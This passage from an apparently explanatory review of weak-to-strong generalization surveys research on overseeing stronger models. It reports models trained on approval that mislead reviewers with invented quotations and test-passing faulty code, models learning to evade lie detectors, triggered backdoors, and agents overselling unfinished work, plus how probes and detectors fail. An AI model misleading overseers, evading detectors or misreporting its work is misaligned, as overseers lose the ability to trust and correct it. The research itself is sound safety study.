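Here μ reflects how strongly correct labels would pull the student toward the right answer, and φ is an upper limit on the supervisor's systematic bias. The expression is positive only while d is greater than φ/μ, so improvement is guaranteed only until the student is about that close to the right answer. After that, the bias may cancel the pull. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because φ describes the supervisor's average error over all possible examples. The theorem also assumes that pretraining has brought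 the student fairly close to the right answer. When the researchers tested hundreds of partly pretrained language models, weak-to-strong generalization appeared only after enough pretraining.

Burns and colleagues had already separated the two kinds of error in a small experiment. They fitted linear classifiers to a GPT-4-family model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor's accuracy. They then randomly flipped correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, and a student trained on these was substantially more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random flips to a limited supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had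 averaged out the flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

### How a student comes to copy its supervisor

With full-sized models and ordinary weak labels, the copying shows up during training. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The student was learning the kinds of mistakes its supervisor tends to make. Ordinary overfitting can't explain the drop, because it happens when a model memorizes examples it has seen repeatedly.

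Burns and colleagues found that stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels peaked raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the chat preferences and 15 on the language tasks. On the language tasks, it was also about 10 points better than stopping according to the weak labels, which is the rule a real overseer could use. The auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student partly toward its own answers, reduced the problem. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping on correct labels instead of weak ones gained only about 5 points with this loss, compared with 15 under plain training.

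Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students repeated some of the supervisors' mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of them, which is encouraging but may not hold for human supervision. Pretraining had not required the strong models to predict a smaller model's answers, but it had trained them to predict what people write, so they may repeat human mistakes more readily.

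Burns and colleagues call this disanalogy *imitation saliency*. Before it is trained on any labels, a future model will probably have a very good internal representation of what a human reviewer would say. Human labels match that representation perfectly, including the mistakes, but match the truth only where the reviewers are right. In weak-to-strong experiments the supervisor is a small model, so the student has no such representation of what its supervisor would say and is more likely to learn the truth. This may inflate results on every task in the 2023 experiment, including chess.

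To see how much difference easy imitation could make, they added a sentence to the end of each question, written in the supervisor's voice, that gave the supervisor's judgment of whether the answer was correct and asked for the student's view. The student could then copy the supervisor just by reading that sentence. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 under plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, since a real model would have to predict a reviewer's judgment, but it shows that a student's ability at the task doesn't keep it from copying the supervisor's mistakes when imitation is easy enough.

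In another test they kept the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed only which labels were wrong. The errors fell on random questions in some sets, and in others on the longest questions, the shortest questions, or those where the ceiling model was least sure or was confidently right. PGR varied widely between sets. When the errors were on the longest questions, the student learned this pattern much faster than it learned a real weak model's mistakes. When the errors were random, the student's accuracy often kept improving throughout training. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what its student will learn.

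Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a bound that makes the tension explicit:

supervisor's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√D

D is the disagreement between student and supervisor, and C is a constant. Training on weak labels is meant to make D small, and as D approaches zero, the student's error approaches the supervisor's. A student can do much better than its supervisor only if D is large, but a large D also allows it to do much worse. In tests with small models that judged which reply was less harmful, students did better when their supervisors were more capable, as the bound suggests.

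EleutherAI tried to remove or correct bad labels on 21 language datasets, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The researchers fitted simple classifiers to the student's internal activations and dropped the 10% of labels that differed most from the classifiers' predictions. They also used the trained student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Neither approach helped consistently. The researchers suggest that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, in which case the results are weak evidence about whether these methods would help on harder tasks.

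### Misleading cues and confident mistakes

Some supervisors make mistakes because they rely on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cows in pastures may rely partly on the grass, and so struggle to recognize a cow in a desert. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) asked when a student can outperform such a supervisor.

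If exceptions such as cows in deserts make up the same share of the supervisor's training data as of the data it labels, the student always beats the supervisor, given enough labels. When the shares differ, the student may fail to beat it even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the difference grows. Experiments on image datasets agreed with the theory. This weakens inferences from games, because experimenters normally divide one pool of puzzles between supervisor and student, which keeps the shares equal. Human overseers, however, learn what misconduct looks like from today's systems and would apply this to systems that behave differently.

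Liu and colleagues also found a remedy that worked consistently across ten pairs of models. After the usual training, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about. They didn't need to know which examples were the exceptions. However, the remedy depends on the student usually being right when it is confident, and there is some evidence that this can fail on the questions where supervisors need help.

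Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for cases where the student was confidently wrong and the supervisor was unsure. They used two datasets in which people had chosen between replies, largely by how harmless the replies were. Each model scored the reply that people preferred from 0 to 1. A case counted if the student's score was below 0.25 and the supervisor's was between 0.25 and 0.75. Across eight combinations of dataset and training method, these cases made up 0.2% to 45.7% of the student's errors.

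The highest figure came from training both supervisor and student with reinforcement learning. On the other dataset, the same recipe gave only 7.3%, and the worst result, 16.2%, came from a supervisor that had only been fine-tuned on preferred replies. Osooli and colleagues call their findings exploratory because they tested only eight settings and one family of models. They propose that a wide spread in the student's confidence scores could be an early warning. The link they found is strong but partly built into the measure, because a student whose scores all lie near 0.5 can't be confidently wrong.

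They call these cases "blind-spot deception", but the measurement doesn't show that the student intended to deceive, or even that it was wrong. An engine could check each answer to a chess puzzle, but here the answer key consists of human preferences, and a student that confidently rejects the preferred reply may have detected a harm that the annotator missed. The same uncertainty affects the auxiliary confidence loss. On language tasks, the answer key showed that a student's confident disagreement with its supervisor was usually an improvement, but an overseer without a key would see only that the two models disagreed.

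### Training on human approval

So far the student has had no influence on the labels. A weak chess model, for example, labels puzzles that nobody designed to fool it. That changes when developers reward a model for answers that people approve. The model can then learn to write answers that exploit any weakness in the reviewers' judgment, which raises their error rate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks with reliable answers, so they could compare approval with correctness. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They trained the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an automatic stand-in for human judgment supplies the reward. For reading, they used one stand-in trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot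 Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

Human reviewers then had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten to judge each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. The share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% in the two reading experiments, and from 30% to 48% for programs. Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

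The trained models defended wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a reviewer wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's program passed all of the reviewer's own tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of an approximation of human approval, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This comparison bears directly on games because the tasks stayed the same, and replacing the exact reward with the approximate one was enough to cause the problem.

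However, the size of the effect is in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind the experiments. In the reading experiments, the stand-in for human judgment never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training saw just the opening of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could only learn to persuade.

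When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model with room for them, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they ran the newer model on the cut passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not use human reviewers. They found milder versions of the same fault in the programming task. About a third of the prompts were cut short, and the tight limit on program length could itself have encouraged dense code.

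They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that the incentive matters less when correct answers earn more reward than wrong ones and the model can find the correct answer. Neither team tested a case that an overseer of a very capable model might face, where the model has the evidence that settles the question but the reward is assigned without it.

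Other experiments confirm that models can exploit this weakness. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz for a reward while a partner tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than human partners who had an incentive to succeed. It raised the quiz takers' accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones. Its influence faded over repeated rounds, which suggests that people partly learn to resist. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for shifting people's beliefs became substantially more prone to misconduct, including fabrication. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that accounted for conduct improved both conduct and persuasiveness.

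Weak-to-strong experiments on preference data usually miss this problem too. Burns and colleagues trained models to predict people's choices, but did not then train a chatbot to produce replies that the predictor scores highly. They leave for future work the question of whether the predictor would stay reliable under that training. A student with a high PGR on a fixed set of replies could still give high scores to bad replies from a chatbot trained to raise those scores.

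### Biased supervisors inside a game

Researchers can also use games to study biased supervisors. They could train a chess supervisor that overrates captures, or one whose accuracy drops toward the end of a long session, and use an engine to measure how much of the bias its student picks up. They could also put the same bias into the answer key, choose a training method by the PGR computed from that key, and measure how much worse it is than the method they would have chosen with the correct key. They couldn't make that last comparison on a task about harm.

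Chess even provides real human mistakes. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their ratings with the Maia programs, which imitate human players at particular skill levels. Such a program could supervise a language model trained on many human games, which would bring the experiment closer to the problem of imitation saliency. Researchers could add persuasion by having a strong model argue for bad moves to a human judge.

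Such experiments would be a good test of the mechanism. If a remedy can't stop a student from learning a simple bias toward captures, there is little reason to trust it with a bias toward flattering answers. Success would be weaker evidence, because the experimenter chooses the bias. Burns and colleagues point out that it is easy to choose errors that a student generalizes well from, such as random ones, but that these are very unlike the errors people would make. Their results range from a PGR near zero when the errors are very easy to copy to large gains when the errors are random. Human supervision presumably lies somewhere between, and finding out where requires data on how people misjudge honesty, harm and research. A weak chess player's mistakes are human, but they come mostly from not seeing far enough ahead.

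A test by Wen, Zhong and colleagues shows that a method that detects a deliberately planted failure may miss other failures. Earlier researchers had trained a model to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, and a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, detected the flawed programs almost perfectly. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from the model trained for approval. One possible reason is that the first model's activations reflected the trigger, while the second model's may have contained no sign that its program was wrong.

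## Honesty: hidden beliefs and features that compete with truth

A model that writes a faulty program has made a mistake if it believes the program works, but has lied if it knows about the fault and hides it. The program could be identical in both cases. A chess engine can check a label from the position alone, but neither a transcript nor a human label shows what a model believed.

### Statement, belief and fact

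Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says, what it believes and what is actually the case. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the fact. It lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. Suppose again that a user asks an assistant whether its code contains a security hole, and that the code does contain one:

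| What the model believes | What it says | Is the statement true? | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a hole | There is a hole | Yes | Yes |
| There is a hole | There is no hole | No | No |
| There is no hole | There is no hole | No | Yes |
| There is no hole | There is a hole | Yes | No |

If the answer key covers only whether the hole exists, an honest mistake counts as a failure and a lie that happens to be true counts as a success. Many experiments that bear on honesty use this kind of key. Burns and colleagues list honesty among the abilities they hope to bring out in a superhuman model, but the task they describe is deciding whether a statement is true or false. A model that did this well would be very useful for checking other models' claims, but it could still lie itself.

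To identify what a model believes, Ren and colleagues ask it the same factual question in two settings. In one, the prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. In the other, they ask neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no claims, add two indirect questions. They treat the neutral answers as the model's belief if those answers are consistent. None of the models in their chart was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), so using accuracy as a proxy for honesty would have reversed the trend.

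This procedure detects a model that changes its answer under pressure. A model that told the same lie in both settings would count as honest but inaccurate. Anthropic uses a similar comparison and also considers it easy to verify that a statement is false but harder to verify that the model knows it is false.

### Christiano's proposed experiment

An overseer who can't observe a model's beliefs might train it to answer truthfully on questions they can check, then rely on its answers to questions they can't, hoping that the honesty carries over. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) proposed testing this with a model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations.

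The experimenters would ask the model questions in English about the grammar, word meanings and tone of French sentences. They would train it on correct answers about grammar and meaning, as if nobody could judge tone, then have bilingual speakers grade its answers about tone. The model must have some information about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. The experiment would test whether its answers reflect that information. Christiano deliberately used only a few categories because a real overseer would face only a few big jumps, such as from questions that people answer with careful thought to questions that people never get right.

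Christiano guessed that training on two categories would not be enough by itself, and suggested also rewarding plausible answers about tone. A reviewer who knows no French can still see that "en colère means 'angry'" fails to answer whether the author is angry or sad. Stricter checks, such as comparing answers to several questions about one sentence, would leave either a model that tells the truth or one that makes things up very convincingly, and he hoped telling the truth would be easier to learn.

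In the comments on the post, one commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%, while Christiano thought a strong positive result had roughly even odds. They agreed that a negative result would count against relying on generalization, but not against methods that help people check answers directly. The commenter argued that many ways of answering would pass the plausibility checks, from complete honesty to varying degrees of coherent inaccuracy, and that earlier attempts to train for plausible output had produced answers of the latter kind. Christiano replied that nobody had seriously tried strict checks, and that staying coherent under enough of them takes so much understanding that telling the truth might be the simplest way to do it.

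Another commenter imagined a likely outcome in which the model gives coherent but wrong answers about tone 17% of the time after training for coherence, and 10% of the time after training on correct answers. The difference would be hard to interpret, because correct answers also teach the model about tone. Christiano said he would tentatively count this as a negative result. PGR is ambiguous for the same reason. A ceiling model trained on correct labels may have learned things that the student never knew, so a low PGR doesn't show that the student was withholding anything.

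Christiano's own biggest concern was that honest answers about French resemble text the model saw in pretraining, while convincing made-up answers do not, so success might depend on the topic. He thought games could avoid this problem, and suggested a StarCraft-playing model that explains the game to people without having read anything about it. He also sketched a Go version in which the model would answer questions such as whether a group of stones is alive and what it predicts its opponent will do.

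A strong engine can usually settle whether the group is alive, so that Go question tests truthfulness. The other question is about the player's own expectations. Many Go programs assign explicit probabilities to possible moves, though, and a researcher could compare these with the expectation the player states. The probabilities might serve as a partial record of what the player believes, which ordinary question-answering tasks lack. The record would be incomplete because the part of the system that writes the explanation may represent the game differently from the part that plays.

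### Why truth might be easier to bring out than a chess move

A student tends to learn whichever concept is most salient among those that fit its labels. One rough measure of salience is how accurately a linear classifier can predict the concept from the model's activations. On some of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that a classifier fitted with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before fitting the classifier with correct ones, the classifier's accuracy rose to 78%. An overseer without correct labels could not fit this classifier, but the result suggests that training on weak labels can make the truth more salient.

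One could therefore argue that games understate what weak supervision could do for honesty. A language model's training text is full of people asserting, denying and correcting claims, and predicting such text probably requires some representation of which claims are true. Good chess moves make up a tiny part of that text. A method that struggles to get a model to play the best move might still get it to distinguish true claims from false ones. The 2023 results fit this argument, since plain training recovered more on language tasks than on chess.

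They also fit *pretraining leakage*, the possibility that the models had already seen people answer similar questions. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when the task resembles familiar text. Their experiment with photographs showed that students can beat supervisors without leakage, but did not measure how much leakage helped on the language tasks.

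Leakage probably affects truth and honesty differently. Human text includes many answers to factual questions but no reliable record of what a future model will believe or intend. A method could therefore do very well on factual questions and still fail to get the model to describe its own plans honestly.

### Finding the truth without labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, provide some of the best evidence that truth is salient. Their method uses no labels from people or from a weaker model. It searches for a set of labels that makes sense as a whole to the pretrained model, using the score

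score = α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The first term, a sum of log probabilities, is high when the labels seem to follow one concept. The second prevents trivial solutions, such as marking everything true. It uses simple rules, for example that two different answers to a math problem can't both be right. The constant α balances the two terms. The search typically starts with eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, repairing contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on.

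Models fine-tuned on these labels matched models trained on correct labels on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is particularly relevant because popular belief and truth conflict on those questions, and the method still found the true answers. That result used a 70-billion-parameter model; an 8-billion-parameter model did moderately worse with these labels than with correct ones. TruthfulQA dates from 2021, so its answers may have leaked into the pretraining data.

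The researchers also used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant, without human labels for which replies are better. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. This is the opposite of what we would expect if good performance were always harder to elicit on fuzzy tasks. But the scores came from another model trained to judge replies, so on chat and safety they don't measure correctness.

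To show where the method fails, Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a dataset that always labelled the poem mentioning the sun as the better one. The instructions asked only which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. No model could have inferred this private preference without labels, but a weak supervisor's labels would have revealed it immediately. For honesty, the greater danger is a task where truth is available to the model but another feature is more salient.

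### Features that compete with truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this danger directly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that standard datasets make the methods look better than they are, because truth is usually the most salient feature, right and wrong examples are balanced, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these properties and tried a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

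Some of the methods use prompts, and others fit a probe to the model's activations. To fit one kind of probe without labels, the researchers add "Yes" to one copy of a claim and "No" to another, then look for a direction in the activations that gives the two copies confident and opposite scores. Truth has this property because a claim and its denial can't both be true, but so does any other yes-or-no feature of the text, such as whether somebody in it agrees with the claim. The researchers instead train an easy-to-hard probe on correct labels for very simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then apply it to the harder task.

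In the clearest test, the 8-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem was correct. The researchers added a sentence in which a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, so the sentence carried no information about correctness. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's agreement reduced accuracy the most because it was the most salient cue.

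This result matters for games because the methods did worse even though the problems still had exact answers. They had done well on the original problems partly because nothing in them was more salient than correctness. Chess puzzles usually lack such distractions too, since no character recommends a move. An experimenter could add one, and a method that failed on those puzzles would be a poor candidate for tasks in which people routinely state their opinions.

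Other tests used features that occur naturally. The LIAR dataset contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and, separately, for political leaning. Every method's answers tracked political leaning when the prompt asked for it. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, nearly every method's answers still agreed more with political leaning, and the exceptions combined many probes into an ensemble. On comments from a news site, most methods' answers tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

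The LIAR result is harder to interpret than the math result on GSM8K. A small model may recognize a statement's politics without knowing whether the statement is true, in which case better elicitation would help little. On GSM8K, the same methods had done better on the same problems before the researchers added the cue, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the drop.

### Rare cases and questions without answers

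Overseers often look for rare events, such as one malicious action among thousands of harmless ones. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of computer commands, using training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They measured how often a method scored a safe sequence better than a malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

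The imbalance had no effect on the easy-to-hard probe because the probe had trained only on comparisons of numbers. This is a rare direct example of learning from a task with unambiguous answers carrying over to a judgment about safety. The transfer was not reliable, since the smaller model's score was much lower and the same kind of probe followed political leaning on LIAR.

Compared with training on a balanced set of GSM8K examples, two kinds of unsupervised probe did as well or better when every training example was wrong, but significantly worse when every example was right. Good results on a balanced set of puzzles are therefore a poor guide to performance when nobody knows the balance of right and wrong examples.

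The last test mixed math solutions with political claims that have no objective answer. An ideal method would give correct solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low ones, and political claims scores near the middle. Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from the math solutions. This share would be about 50% for a method that was equally confident about both kinds of example, and close to 100% for an ideal method. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, even though some ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time. Tests on chess puzzles can't detect this fault because every puzzle has an answer.

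Combining unsupervised and easy-to-hard training, or averaging many probes, helped in some tests but not reliably. The setup also favored the unsupervised probes, since the researchers used the answer key to decide which end of each direction meant "true". But they tested no methods that fine-tune the model and no weak-to-strong methods, though they point out that some of these rely on a similar preference for confident answers. They also acknowledge that some datasets are unrealistic. Math solutions and political claims look so different that some methods just told the two sources apart.

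These gaps mean the results don't contradict those of Wen, Ankner and colleagues, who fine-tuned their models and used datasets without a planted competing feature. Truth can be salient enough to find without labels, yet less salient than a character's opinion. Weak labels might help rule out the competing feature, because a supervisor that is right 70% of the time provides some evidence against a feature that is right only half the time. They would help much less if the character's opinion also misled the supervisor, since the student could then learn that mistake from the labels.

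Canavan and colleagues warn that these methods could fail silently in real use. If a developer uses one to find misconduct that people can't recognize, the developer will have no correct labels to check whether the method is tracking something other than misconduct.

### Training with a lie detector

Some researchers have tried to observe belief more directly by reading a model's activations. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a detector on a small set of labeled lies and used it to decide which reviewer would label each reply in a much larger set. Flagged replies went to an expensive reviewer who can recognize lies, and the rest went to a cheap reviewer who prefers a convincing lie to the truth. They simulated both reviewers with fixed rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.

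Suppose the detector catches a share p of all lies. A model that always lied would average 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p. Telling the truth would get 1, so always lying scores higher only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. But a model that learned which lies the detector misses would get 2 for each of them, even if there were few. Training can therefore teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector.

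In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, when the model trained on replies it generated itself, some runs ended with deception rates above 85% and replies that evaded the lie detector. Other runs became honest when the detector caught enough lies or a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. A training method that learned only from existing replies kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. The models had received some honesty training before the experiment.

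Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) extended this to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of replies for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The trend is favorable, though they ran few experiments at the largest size.

The detector was much less practical when its training data came from a different task. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of conversation wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest replies from a Llama model. One trained on pressure prompts from MASK flagged 3.7%, and one trained on simple true and false statements flagged 14%. For Qwen models, the MASK detector flagged between 43% and 67%. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the detector's training data must match the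 task, which is a serious obstacle if nobody has labeled lies for that task. Training on simple facts did carry over to lies in conversation, but with many more false alarms.

Both experiments also make lies unusually easy to define. A reply counts as deceptive if it contradicts information in the conversation, such as when the model denies a data leak described in a memo. This makes honesty fully observable, which it normally isn't. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor could find these lies just by reading the text, and they want to test detectors where the relevant information is hidden.

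### The problem of labeling lies

Testing a detector on hidden beliefs requires examples of models that definitely believe one thing and say another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have enough of these. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex, without intending to make Alice believe anything. A model that lies in a fictional scenario may be role-playing. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be sincere.

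Games of deception partly avoid this problem. In Mafia, the rules determine who the killer is, so the experimenter knows when a player's denial is false and that the player has enough information to know this. But lying is an accepted move in the game, so the objection about playing a part applies fully, and a detector that worked on Mafia might be recognizing a role rather than dishonesty.

In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build better examples. They trained models to hold a secret belief and deny it, and kept only cases where the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning. One model believed the user was female. It used feminine word endings when translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

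In tests on 31 models that were prompted to lie, all the detectors did better on the more capable models. Most of them failed on secrets that models had been trained to keep. Balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for one probe, from 0.85 to 0.50 for a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe that read the model's activations as it answered whether it had lied. The first two also did poorly when a prompt produced the same secretive behavior, so training alone can't explain their decline.

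A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that this circularity is hard to escape, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only lies that someone can detect. A chess experiment avoids this limit because the engine can label positions that defeat every method under test.

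Smith and colleagues don't rule out that detectors trained in simple settings will work in complex ones, and note that this kind of generalization has succeeded elsewhere in machine learning. The results on trained secrets give reason for caution, because a researcher who had seen only the prompted lies would have wrongly expected detection to keep improving as models became more capable.

### Overselling work that is hard to check

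In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI systems in ordinary use often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not. In his experience this happened mostly on large or difficult tasks, on tasks outside routine software engineering, and on tasks that a program can't easily check. He suspects that training rewarded work on such tasks for looking successful.

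This is a personal observation, based mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and newer models have appeared since. Greenblatt says that he runs agents for long periods on very hard problems, and that this unusual use probably makes the behavior more common and more visible. He also often can't tell a lack of honesty from a lack of ability. But when he asked the models whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not, so the information was available to them even though they had left it out of their reports.

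If Greenblatt's account is right, tests on easily checked tasks would make models look more honest than they are elsewhere, because developers can catch and penalize false claims of success on those tasks. But his evidence doesn't separate the effect of checkability from those of difficulty and length, because the tasks were also harder and longer. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. He thought a similar problem was very likely to persist on work where experts often disagree and checking an answer is hardly easier than producing one.

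## Harm: contested values and rules that change

Questions about harm can stay open even when everyone has the same facts, whereas someone who could see everything an assistant believed could settle most questions about its honesty. If an agent cancels a household's insurance to cut its bills, reviewers who count exposure to risk as harm will say it has harmed the household, while others will say there is no harm unless the house burns down. The right label may also change when the company running the agent revises its policy. Chess has neither problem, because everyone agrees that checkmate wins and its definition stays the same.

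### How much raters disagree

Most datasets have three to five raters per item, too few to tell an even split from a near consensus. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They then dropped 19 raters for careless work. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of "unsafe". Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

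Safety experts also labeled every conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts alone called 30% of the conversations unsafe, and the crowd alone called 4% unsafe. A model that predicted the crowd's majority perfectly would therefore match the experts' labels on 66% of conversations.

In agreement statistics, 0 means the agreement that guessing would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. For judgments of hate speech, *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports 0.66 among people and 0.86 among nine language models. The models' higher agreement doesn't make them better judges, since they may share the same mistakes. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found lower agreement among three automated judges, at 0.66 for one pair and just under 0.5 for the other two pairs. Averaged over many samples, the judges showed similar trends, so the choice of judge matters less for comparing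 models than for labeling a particular case.

To study where people disagree about harm, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm). They chose mostly borderline requests, so their data can't show how common disagreement is in general. Ratings varied most for requests of middling to high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The content of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' traits, such as education and experience of online abuse, explained about 2%, or 7% with combinations of traits included. Balancing a panel by such traits would therefore not remove much of the disagreement.

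Raters seldom disagree completely about harm. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and almost none were between opposite ends of the scale. Many judgments of harm may therefore be nearly as clear-cut as the answer to a chess puzzle. But Li and colleagues argue that safety datasets contain too many clear cases and too few borderline cases, where systems are most likely to fail.

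### Disagreement that isn't error

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons why raters disagree: someone misunderstood the task, the policy is ambiguous, or people hold different values. They fitted a set of simple rules to each DICES rater's labels and compared those rules with ones fitted to the experts' labels.

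Some raters mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the instructions asked them to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting a false claim. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The experts labeled such replies safe, but the policy doesn't clearly say they are, and the objection is reasonable.

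In studies that separate these causes, error explains only a minority of disagreements. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reviewed their own disagreements and attributed 2% to 21% of them to error, depending on the question. They often judged both labels correct, and most of the remaining cases were subjective. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of chat preferences in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements.

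*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) checked whether raters disagreed because some had misread the posts. For posts that some raters called hateful and others merely offensive, it compared the words that raters had highlighted to justify their labels. Raters who disagreed about the label had highlighted much the same words, with an average overlap of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for raters who agreed. They had apparently read the posts the same way but differed on what counts as hateful.

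Having more people label an item averages out random errors but doesn't resolve a difference in values. If 60% of the population considers an action harmful, a panel of ten thousand will still split about 60 to 40. A supervisor whose labels reflect only one side's values resembles the biased supervisor in the theory of Yao, Wang and colleagues, where collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias. However, their theory assumes the supervisor departs from a correct answer, and a contested case may not have one.

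### What full recovery means when raters split

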